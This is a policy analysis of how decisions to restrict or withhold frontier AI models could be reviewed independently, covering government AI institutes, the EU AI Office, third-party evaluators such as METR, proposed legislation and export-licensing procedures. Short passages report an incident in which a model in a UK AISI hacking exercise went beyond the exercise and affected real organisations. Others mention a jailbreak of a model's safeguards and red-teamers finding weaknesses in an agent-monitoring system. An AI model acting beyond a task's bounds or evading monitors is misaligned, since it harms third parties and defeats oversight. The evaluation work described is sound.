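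In October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

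The Associated Press story appears to describe the same arrangement a month later. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals, said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the news agency that the administration might politicise the centre's findings or soften them to please the industry.

The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISI. In a statement, it said that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked his science advisers for a report on risks. The closest thing to an official explanation for the move came in October, when a White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Supporters also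 think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money.

Those are sensible reasons for moving an adviser, but they count against using CAISI as a reviewer. Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. CAISI's officials would be judging the people they report to if they reviewed that request, and the head of their own department if they reviewed Lutnick's June order. An informal arrangement also makes it harder for outsiders to tell who could have influenced a finding.

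### CAISI's part in the June order

On 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the order, Anthropic reported that CAISI viewed both the original and improved safeguards on Fable 5 favourably. Because CAISI's public reports were on hold, outsiders had only the company's summary. They could not see how many ways around the safeguards the testers had tried, how long the testers had spent or what they had unlocked.

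If the summary is fair, it is some evidence that CAISI's staff could speak frankly, because they praised the original safeguards even though Lutnick, their secretary, had restricted the model over a way to bypass them. But the praise became public only when it could no longer embarrass him. It is unclear whether the staff had reached this view earlier and, if so, whether Lutnick heard it.

Lutnick's department imposed the restriction, examined the model and approved its return. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes him as writing that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the department under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but said the affair showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

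The conflict would damage a review even if every tester were honest. If the testers found the bypass serious, they would look to Anthropic as if they were supporting their boss, and if they found it trivial, they would put their careers at risk. If CAISI took part in the government's reported test of Fable 5 before its release, reviewing the order would also require it to judge whether its own testing had missed something.

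CAISI could also come to favour the developers. On 30 June Anthropic promised the government a significant amount of computing power for testing and research, and said its technical staff would work alongside government evaluators. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. Such help probably improves the tests, and asking for a better-funded tester is hardly a sign of bad faith. But with $10 million a year, CAISI may grow dependent on the developers' computing power, which would give it a reason not to offend them.

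### UK AISI and Mythos 5.1

UK AISI does not have CAISI's conflict over the American restrictions, because it belongs to a different government. It also has about eight times CAISI's funding. But the British government has its own interest, because Lutnick's order cut off British users along with everyone else abroad. A British reviewer might lean towards wider access, at least for British companies.

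The UK institute's bigger weakness is that it can test a model only if the developer agrees. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before its launch on 1 September, although similar US organisations had received access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported the refusal. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. An outside check is most useful for this kind of release, because the model had relaxed safeguards and went only to approved partners in Project Glasswing.

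ITPro asked Anthropic for its reasons but had received no answer by publication. In *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, Oral (2026) adds that only selected US organisations could use the model for the time being. Such a rule would automatically exclude a British institute, but it would not show who wanted the rule. Anthropic may have chosen it after its experience with export controls in June, or American officials may have asked for it. According to the Financial Times, British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies.

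Another possible motive is retaliation for a report that UK AISI had published four weeks before the launch. UK AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld the next model for this reason, and the two were still on good enough terms to publish their investigations of the incident side by side in October.

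UK AISI published a report on the incident even though the report embarrassed a company it depends on for access, and even though its own choice to leave the internet connected was part of what happened. That is a good sign of independence. But a body that runs powerful models without safeguards can cause accidents, and someone else would have to review those.

The Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. But on 25 September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. This was Anthropic's second refusal within a month, so bad publicity over Mythos 5.1 had evidently not changed its mind.

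Voluntary access is still useful. It let UK AISI work for years on models it had no legal right to see, and companies may share more with a partner than with an inspector. But a developer can end the arrangement whenever it likes, including when it has made a decision it would rather not defend. A reviewer could reduce this problem by signing agreements that cover every frontier model for a fixed number of years, and by announcing each refusal along with the developer's reason or the fact that it gave none.

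Even a willing developer might be unable to help. Under the licence requirement in Lutnick's June order, UK AISI's staff would presumably have needed the US government's permission to test whether the order was justified.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office depends less on goodwill. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

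The European Commission's AI Office can ask a developer for technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. It can evaluate the model itself if these are not enough, or to investigate a "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm in the EU from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can ask for access through the model's programming interface or to its source code, and can appoint outside experts to test it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

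The Commission has powers over developers that UK AISI and CAISI lack. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

The law also provides for a scientific panel of experts selected by the Commission. They must be independent of AI developers, take instructions from nobody and publicly declare their interests. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a reasoned warning called a qualified alert. If the panel needs information from a developer, it can ask the Commission to obtain it.

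The panel is the most independent part of the system, but the Commission decides whether to act on an alert. The Commission is a political body that wants Europe's AI industry to grow and negotiates with Washington over trade. If it restricted a model, it would have tested the model, judged the evidence and issued the order, much the same roles that Lutnick's department combines. Testing by the panel's experts would help if the Commission published their findings.

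All these powers concern models that are too dangerous or whose developers have broken the rules. No provision lets the Commission order a developer to release a model, or to serve a second bank because it already serves another. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office that its developer has broken the law, but refusing a customer does not break it. Competition law can occasionally force a dominant company to supply a customer, but a different department of the Commission enforces it.

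The AI Act's duties for these models also apply only once a developer puts a model on the EU market, and the law exempts research and testing before that point. If Anthropic offers a model only to American organisations, the AI Office probably has no power to examine it. A developer can therefore avoid inspection by keeping its model out of Europe, but it could not avoid a domestic regulator this way. Britain would have the same problem if it required testing for models sold there.

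The AI Office could do more about a limited release that includes some European customers. The law covers commercial supply even when it is free, so a programme like Project Glasswing would probably count. The Commission could then ask for the developer's risk assessment and check whether it matched what the developer had told the customers it refused. If the developer had told the Commission that its safeguards made the model safe for any bank, but told a rejected bank that the danger was too great, the Commission would find a contradiction that the bank could not have found alone. It could not order the developer to give the bank access, and confidentiality rules might prevent it from telling the bank what it had found.

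The AI Office can do nothing about a restriction order from the US government. Even if its powers had been in force in June, Anthropic would not have broken EU law by switching off Fable 5 in Europe.

### Measuring danger and weighing exclusion

These institutes exist mainly to measure danger. Capability tests help estimate the harm that restricting a model prevents, but not the harm of denying access, such as a hospital finding its software flaws a month late or a company losing customers to a rival with access.

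UK AISI described its priorities as misuse, the effects of AI on people and society, models that act without human control, and the strength of safeguards. It considered the science too young for its tests to certify that a model was safe. So an institute that reviewed an access decision would rely on an incomplete estimate of the danger and almost no estimate of the benefits lost by restricting access.

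Institutes could measure part of what defenders lose when a model is restricted, using methods they already have. UK AISI describes studies that compare how well people do a task with an AI system and with existing tools such as internet search. Testers normally use these studies to measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. They could study defenders the same way, by giving one group of hospital security staff the restricted model and another group an older one, then counting the flaws each group finds and fixes. This would take time, but it would give officials an estimate of a loss they otherwise have to guess.

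Testing cannot settle whether Anthropic chose its partners fairly, whether Lutnick should have spared the company's foreign employees, or how much risk a country should accept in exchange for better defences. Those are judgments about fairness, law and politics, and a skilled tester has no special authority to make them.

An institute's incentives could also bias its reviews. It would lean towards caution because people will blame it for clearing a model that later helps with a serious attack, but few will notice if it exaggerates a danger and thousands of companies lose a useful tool. CAISI may feel pressure in the other direction because it is the industry's contact point and is part of an administration that wants American companies to win. These pressures are reasons not to let an institute decide the case, though they don't justify ignoring its measurements.

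### Finding facts for another body to weigh

An institute may be more useful if it establishes the facts and someone else makes the decision. In the dispute over Fable 5, many of the important facts were technical. Anthropic has been drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires and how easily other people could discover the technique.

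An institute could answer all four questions in a report. The deciding body would then consider what customers had lost and whether a worldwide shutdown was proportionate. The companies that wrote the scale have an interest in its results, so the reviewer should be free to add its own questions.

Mingyan Liu proposes a similar division of labour in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Under her proposal, federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute would act as assessors, and government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict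 outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money.

This would help guard against capture by developers. It would do less to limit the government's influence, because the Defense Department would choose the assessors and agencies within the same administration would still make the decisions. Liu also aims to improve how models are classified, which happens before any dispute over access. For independent review, the centres' reports would have to go to a body outside the agencies that imposed the restriction.

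Facts and judgments are also hard to separate. CAISI's reported view that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" is a judgment, and it doesn't specify how strong they needed to be. A more useful report would include how many people tried to get around the safeguards, how many hours they spent, how often they succeeded and what the model then did for them. It would also list what the testers had not tried. UK AISI acknowledges that testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, so a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one.

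The choice of tests can determine the result. Testers who examine only the technique in Amazon's report may miss a worse one, while those who search for any weakness will probably find something. Both sides should be able to propose tests before the work begins, and the deciding body should set the final list. A second institute could repeat the most important tests. UK AISI and its American counterpart had begun joint testing under an earlier agreement, but a nationality restriction like the one in June would hinder such work unless it exempted reviewers.

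The institute should send its report to the deciding body and both parties at the same time, and publish a version that leaves out usable attack methods. Otherwise, the secretary could hold back a finding that undermined the order, or the developer could publish only the findings in its favor.

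## External auditors as reviewers

Private organisations also test frontier models and inspect developers' safety work. They don't work for the commerce secretary, so they avoid the conflict of interest that CAISI would face in a dispute over a restriction order. But they depend on developers for access. They also spend nearly all their time looking for dangers that a developer has missed. A customer who complains about withholding needs a reviewer to check whether the developer has exaggerated the dangers.

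### METR and Apollo Research

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It tests models before release, reviews developers' risk reports and probes their internal defences. According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

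Apollo Research tests models for strategic deception and similar behaviour. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social mission. Apollo Research (2026) cited fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations, and said a separate team would build products, starting with software for monitoring AI agents. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo promises to help prevent a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality. Such a race could easily happen if assessors compete for customers who would prefer an easy test.

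Developers largely decide whether outsiders assess them. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), writes that developers may engage assessors at whatever times and depths are most likely to produce meaningful results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Developers did 68% of these evaluations internally. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers they helped evaluate.

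METR says it is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, though they give it significant free use of their models. In August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. It could therefore survive financially if a report offended a developer, but it would lose the model access that makes its reports useful.

Developers have also had a say in what assessors publish. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded one arrangement in which outside testers could publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. METR obtained better terms for a pilot in early 2026, in which it studied whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The four companies shared their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the public report.

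Companies in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could redact their own confidential information or leave without the public knowing. METR also admits in the report that the need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgments. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but a reviewer of access decisions couldn't work this way. It would have to compare different companies' models, and it couldn't let a company withdraw when the case was going badly.

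METR has come closest to acting as a reviewer when it has checked developers' arguments. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR (2026) examined the argument using some non-public material and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support it. A reviewer could examine a company's reasons for withholding a model in much the same way.

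### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the information behind them, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators would see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic said evaluators should have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

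EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Under the reported terms, Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them.

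On 5 November METR published its first report under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, had told French readers that the company would be unable to silence the evaluators, which was true of their conclusions but much less true of their evidence.

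Evelyn Aswad, a law professor, asked in October whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight (Aswad (2026), *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Just Security). The blogger SE Gyges had already answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges (2026)), arguing that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties are a fair worry, though they did not stop METR from criticising the February report. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, as it can UK AISI's.

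Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and said, when announcing this, that pooled or government funding would be better. The company has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

### The four assurance levels

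*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defines a proper audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information. Some of the paper's more than 40 authors work for METR, Apollo or other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the idea as well as experience of the problem.

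The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, if that information is accurate | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Whether the company as a whole is managing its risks well | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
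| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | The same with more confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence that the auditor need not assume the company is honest | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | No |

An AAL-1 audit of Mythos Preview might have confirmed that the model was as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic said, but it could not have shown that Anthropic withheld the model for that reason. An auditor would need at least AAL-2 to show that. At that level, the auditor could use decision records and staff interviews to learn what the company's leaders knew and which other options they discussed. The company might still have hidden an embarrassing document. A reviewer can probably accept that risk in most cases, as financial auditors do, provided it states the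 level of assurance plainly.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when they no longer hold. This would suit access decisions particularly well. An auditor might agree in April that a model is too dangerous to release, but that finding should lapse if a competitor launches an equally capable model in July.

### Whether developers act on the findings

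An auditor who can't compel a developer to act depends on the developer to respond to its findings. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence that developers do respond. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might amount to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

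The researchers had set criteria in advance for a significant risk, and 179 findings met them. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response. They counted a response only if the company had documented a specific mitigation and explicitly attributed it. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

Developers may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings counted as having no response, because the count leaves out companies that fixed a problem quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. A company might have good reason to keep quiet, since describing a fix can help attackers find the same weakness elsewhere. The Belfer Center researchers limit their conclusion to the public evidence. The lack of public evidence is still a problem for outsiders, who can't tell whether a company quietly fixed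 a weakness or did nothing.

The study treats a new restriction on access as one possible response to a dangerous finding. It has no category for a finding that a restriction is unnecessary, so it offers little guidance on how a developer would react to one. Many developers would presumably welcome the chance to sell more widely, but a company that benefits from exclusivity might not.

### Licensed verification under the FRONTIER Act

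Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for outside verification on the grounds that the public learned of July's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for this kind of verification. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill with the emergency orders, would require it of the biggest companies.

According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government. The assessor would continually judge whether the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. It could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. A developer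 that broke these rules, for example by turning the assessor away, would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. The summary lists no corresponding duty to report that an existing order seems unnecessary. The assessor would already know the model, so it could probably give a useful opinion within days. A small amendment could require the assessor to send a report on each emergency order to the secretary, the developer and any reviewing court.

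However, in the July version of the bill, an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary licenses the assessors. An assessor whose report called an order baseless would be contradicting the boss of the official who licenses it. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, would report every year on the market for these assessors and on their independence from the AI industry. If assessors review restriction orders, that annual report should also cover their independence from the Commerce Department.

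The bill would also require annual audits of a larger group of developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. These audits would check whether a company complies with its own published framework, which must cover decisions to deploy models. If Anthropic had promised in its framework to release a model once its safeguards passed a certain test, an auditor could report that the safeguards had passed and the model was still unavailable. But the company writes the framework, subject to minimum requirements, and could leave itself plenty of discretion.

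### State law

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and say how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but the law does not require an independent audit. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. They wrote in November that California had only begun to implement the law and needed a stronger system of evaluation. New York has followed with a similar framework in the RAISE Act, and Illinois in SB 315.

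The FRONTIER Act targets all three laws. It would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. States would keep control of their own purchasing, so a state might still be able to refuse to buy from a developer that did not let an outsider review its refusals of access. The developer might argue, however, that this amounted to an auditing requirement.

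### Audits look for models released too freely

Almost all of this work is about danger. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers whether models have harmful tendencies, whether they could get away with serious harm, and how fast AI is speeding up its own development. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. Neither list includes the losses of customers who are refused a model.

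An audit can therefore cover a withheld model without examining the decision to withhold it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased model, Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, could only offer plausible reasons for not releasing it, such as that it might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous, or likely to help competitors advance faster. METR has reviewed the sections of Anthropic's report on misalignment and automated research. A customer could not learn from a favourable review of those sections why Anthropic had not released Model 2.

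The assessors' outlook may also matter. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that many evaluators belong to one network that grew on donations from the effective altruism movement that were nominally for AI safety and reducing risks to human existence. He is concerned about their independence from the industry. An excluded bank might worry instead that people who chose this work because they fear AI will find it hard to call a model too tightly restricted. METR's stated mission of helping the world avoid catastrophic mistakes is a good reason to trust it to report a danger, but a weaker reason to trust it to weigh that danger against the bank's losses.

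When a government orders a restriction, the auditor's main problem is getting access to the government's evidence. A contract with Anthropic could not have obliged Amazon or the Commerce Department to hand over the report on Fable 5's safeguards, let alone any secret intelligence. An auditor could still have tested the developer's side of the argument. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day OpenAI began its restricted preview, so at least one outside organisation had first-hand knowledge of the model while the White House's request was in force.

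### Testing the claim that a model is too dangerous to release

The claim that a model is too dangerous to release is a safety claim, so the audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover it. Suppose a European bank had challenged Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview. The auditor would need the model, with and without safeguards, and the complete record of Anthropic's tests, including failed attempts. It would also need to know which safeguards Anthropic had tried, because the company cited their weakness as a second reason for withholding the model.

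Anthropic's published examples were probably among the most impressive, so the auditor should choose its own from the thousands of flaws the company said the model had found. If it drew 60 at random and all of them proved genuine, it could be about 95% confident that at least 95% of the list was genuine. Where Anthropic had published a cryptographic hash of a document, the auditor could also confirm that nobody had altered the document since. It would then have to judge how serious the flaws were and how much expert help the model had needed to find them, because a model that needs a specialist at every step is less dangerous in the hands of the general public.

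The auditor should next give the same tasks to the best models already available. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has pointed out that a weaker model can beat a stronger one if the software around it is better, EconoTimes reports. The auditor should therefore give each model the best software and the same budget. Otherwise, a poor set-up for the available models could make the withheld one look uniquely dangerous. The auditor should also test defensive work. OpenAI had offered the European banks GPT-5.5 as a substitute for Mythos, and an auditor could have run both models on a bank's software to see how much worse off the bank was without Mythos.

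To review the partner list, the auditor would need every application and expression of interest, including those Anthropic refused, and the reasons Anthropic recorded at the time. It could then look for similar organisations that received different answers. It should also know which applicants were investors or major customers. Amazon and Google were both launch partners and have large investments in Anthropic. That alone is weak evidence of favouritism, because they also maintain software that much of the world depends on. The evidence would be stronger if a smaller company with equally critical software had met the same criteria and been turned away.

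The last set of evidence concerns the alternatives Anthropic considered. The company might have sold access only to customers whose identity it had checked, or scanned customers' software itself and given them only the repairs. The auditor would ask whether anyone had estimated the risk and revenue of each option, and why the company rejected it. The auditor would also examine records of computing capacity, because if Anthropic could not have served the general public anyway, safety may not have been the only reason for the limited release. Forecasts and messages written before the announcement deserve more weight than explanations prepared after a complaint.

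METR's three-week exercises at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that a small team could do much of this within a month if the company cooperated. Evaluators already working inside the company would be quicker. They would need a contract that lets them examine commercial records as well as safety tests, and tell the bank whether the evidence supported Anthropic's reasons for refusing it access.

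## Boards modelled on export licensing and research ethics

An auditor can establish many of the facts behind an access decision, but someone still has to weigh them. Other fields use standing boards for this. Committees of officials settle disputes over which foreign buyers may receive sensitive American technology, ethics boards decide whether researchers may experiment on people, and a US advisory board once advised on whether journals should publish research on making bird flu spread through the air. In 2022 four academics proposed a board for AI models.

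### The review board proposed in 2022

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) objected in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* to each developer setting its own release policy. They thought that one careless release could do a lot of harm, and that developers would learn faster if they shared what they knew. At the time, Meta was releasing models openly, while Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest ones.

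The proposed foundation models review board would have decided less than its name suggests. The proposal used "release" to mean giving outside researchers access to a model, its code or its data, so the board would not have decided whether a model could be sold to the public.

A developer would first announce which models it was willing to share. A researcher would then submit a two- to three-page proposal describing the purpose of the work, the access it required and the possible harms. At least three board members, including one from the developer, would judge the proposal's scientific merit, its importance and its plan for avoiding harm. The board would recommend approval, rejection or deferral. The developer would make the final decision, but the wider research community would know if it went against the board's recommendation.

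Liang and colleagues wanted a board with members from universities, industry and civil society. They expected the public to distrust a board dominated by developers, but feared that a board with no developers would get little done. They hoped that norms would emerge from a series of cases, and did not try to write general rules in advance.

Nobody seems to have set the board up. In early 2023 there was no standards body for release decisions, or an obvious organisation to convene the discussion. Bommasani and Liang later discussed release as a matter for regulation in *Considerations for governing open foundation models*, written with Kapoor and seven others. Developers may have seen little to gain from the 2022 plan, which relied on them to volunteer to hear advice they could ignore.

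The procedure would still work for choosing partners for a withheld model. Under it, a European bank that wanted Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have known how to apply and what the board thought of its application. But the procedure would not have helped anyone who thought Anthropic should release the model to everybody, because the developer decides what to offer before the board sees anything.

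### How an ordinary export licence works

A US company that wants to sell a controlled product abroad applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* describes the procedure. BIS has nine days to check the application and can then approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, return it because the sale needs no licence, or refer it to other departments.

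The State, Defense and Energy departments may review any application, though they can tell BIS that they don't need to see certain types. Energy looks mainly for nuclear risks and Defense for military ones, while State's concerns also include terrorism, crime control and sanctions. They have 30 days to answer. A department that wants an application refused must give reasons and cite the law and the regulation behind them. If a department misses the deadline, BIS assumes it has no objection.

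When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, where the applicant can appear in person. The committee's chair decides. A department that disagrees can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the president. The two higher bodies decide by majority vote.

| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
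|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | State, Defense, Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | 14 | 53 |
| Request to go higher | A dissenting department, through a Senate-confirmed official | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Request to go higher | The head of a dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the commerce secretary as chair | 11 | 85 |
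| Appeal to the president | The head of a dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, the official limit for settling an application or sending it to the president. Cases can take longer because some time doesn't count towards the limit, such as time spent on checking the buyer or getting assurances from a foreign government. BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* also describes the 14 days as an average, although the regulation sets them as a limit.

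If BIS intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant within five days of deciding. It has to give the legal basis, any changes that would make it reconsider and, as far as national security allows, the specific considerations behind the refusal. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and 45 days to appeal once the refusal is final. Anthropic complained in June that it had received no specific details of the government's concern, and this notice is meant to provide roughly that information.

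### The letter that bypassed the committees

Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses these letters, which it does not publish, to tell a company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers, often in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, which was unprecedented, and the courts would have to decide whether it was lawful.

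Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy. S&P Global quotes him saying "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a licence. The other departments normally get involved only when a company applies for the licence the letter requires.

That may be tolerable when the letter concerns one customer for one machine. In Anthropic's case, the new requirement by itself led to a damaging worldwide shutdown. If Anthropic had applied for a licence the same evening, the other departments could have taken until the 39th day to answer, whereas Lutnick withdrew the order on the 18th.

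Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said it resulted from the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. CAISI's researchers had reportedly praised Fable 5's safeguards, and it is unclear how that praise fits with the assessment. A State Department official with the right to object could at least have asked to see the assessment before the letter went out.

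It is hard to know whether a sign-off requirement would have stopped the order. The State Department might have objected on behalf of allies whose companies lost access. But the Defense Department would also have had a say, and it was already feuding with Anthropic.

The other departments might have had more success in narrowing it. A licence to share technology with a company normally covers its permanent foreign employees, but the June letter excluded Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for those employees, and for the foreign staff of the listed organisations, in a later letter of 26 June, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Officials who regularly handle licences might have suggested that exemption at the start.

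### Officials who check other officials

The licensing committees have several features that a reviewer of restriction orders would need. Their members can see secret intelligence, and they come from departments with different priorities. A department can't block a sale by ignoring it, and it has to put its objections in writing. If the Commerce Department is too strict or too lenient, another department can escalate the case.

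However, every member works for the president, who also makes the final decision. The commerce secretary chairs the highest board, so Lutnick would have presided over any dispute about his own order that reached it. The departments' different interests are a useful check on a routine chip sale, but they may matter little once the White House has taken a side.

The applicant can speak at the Operating Committee, but only a department can escalate a case. Customers and researchers have no standing. The process starts when a company applies to sell, so it could not handle a complaint that a developer is withholding a model.

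Secrecy makes all this harder for outsiders to judge. Under a statute reproduced by CustomsMobile, congressional committees receive details of licence applications, including the applicant, product, end user and decision, subject to confidentiality rules. Because those details concern applications, they might not include a letter that imposes a new requirement. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

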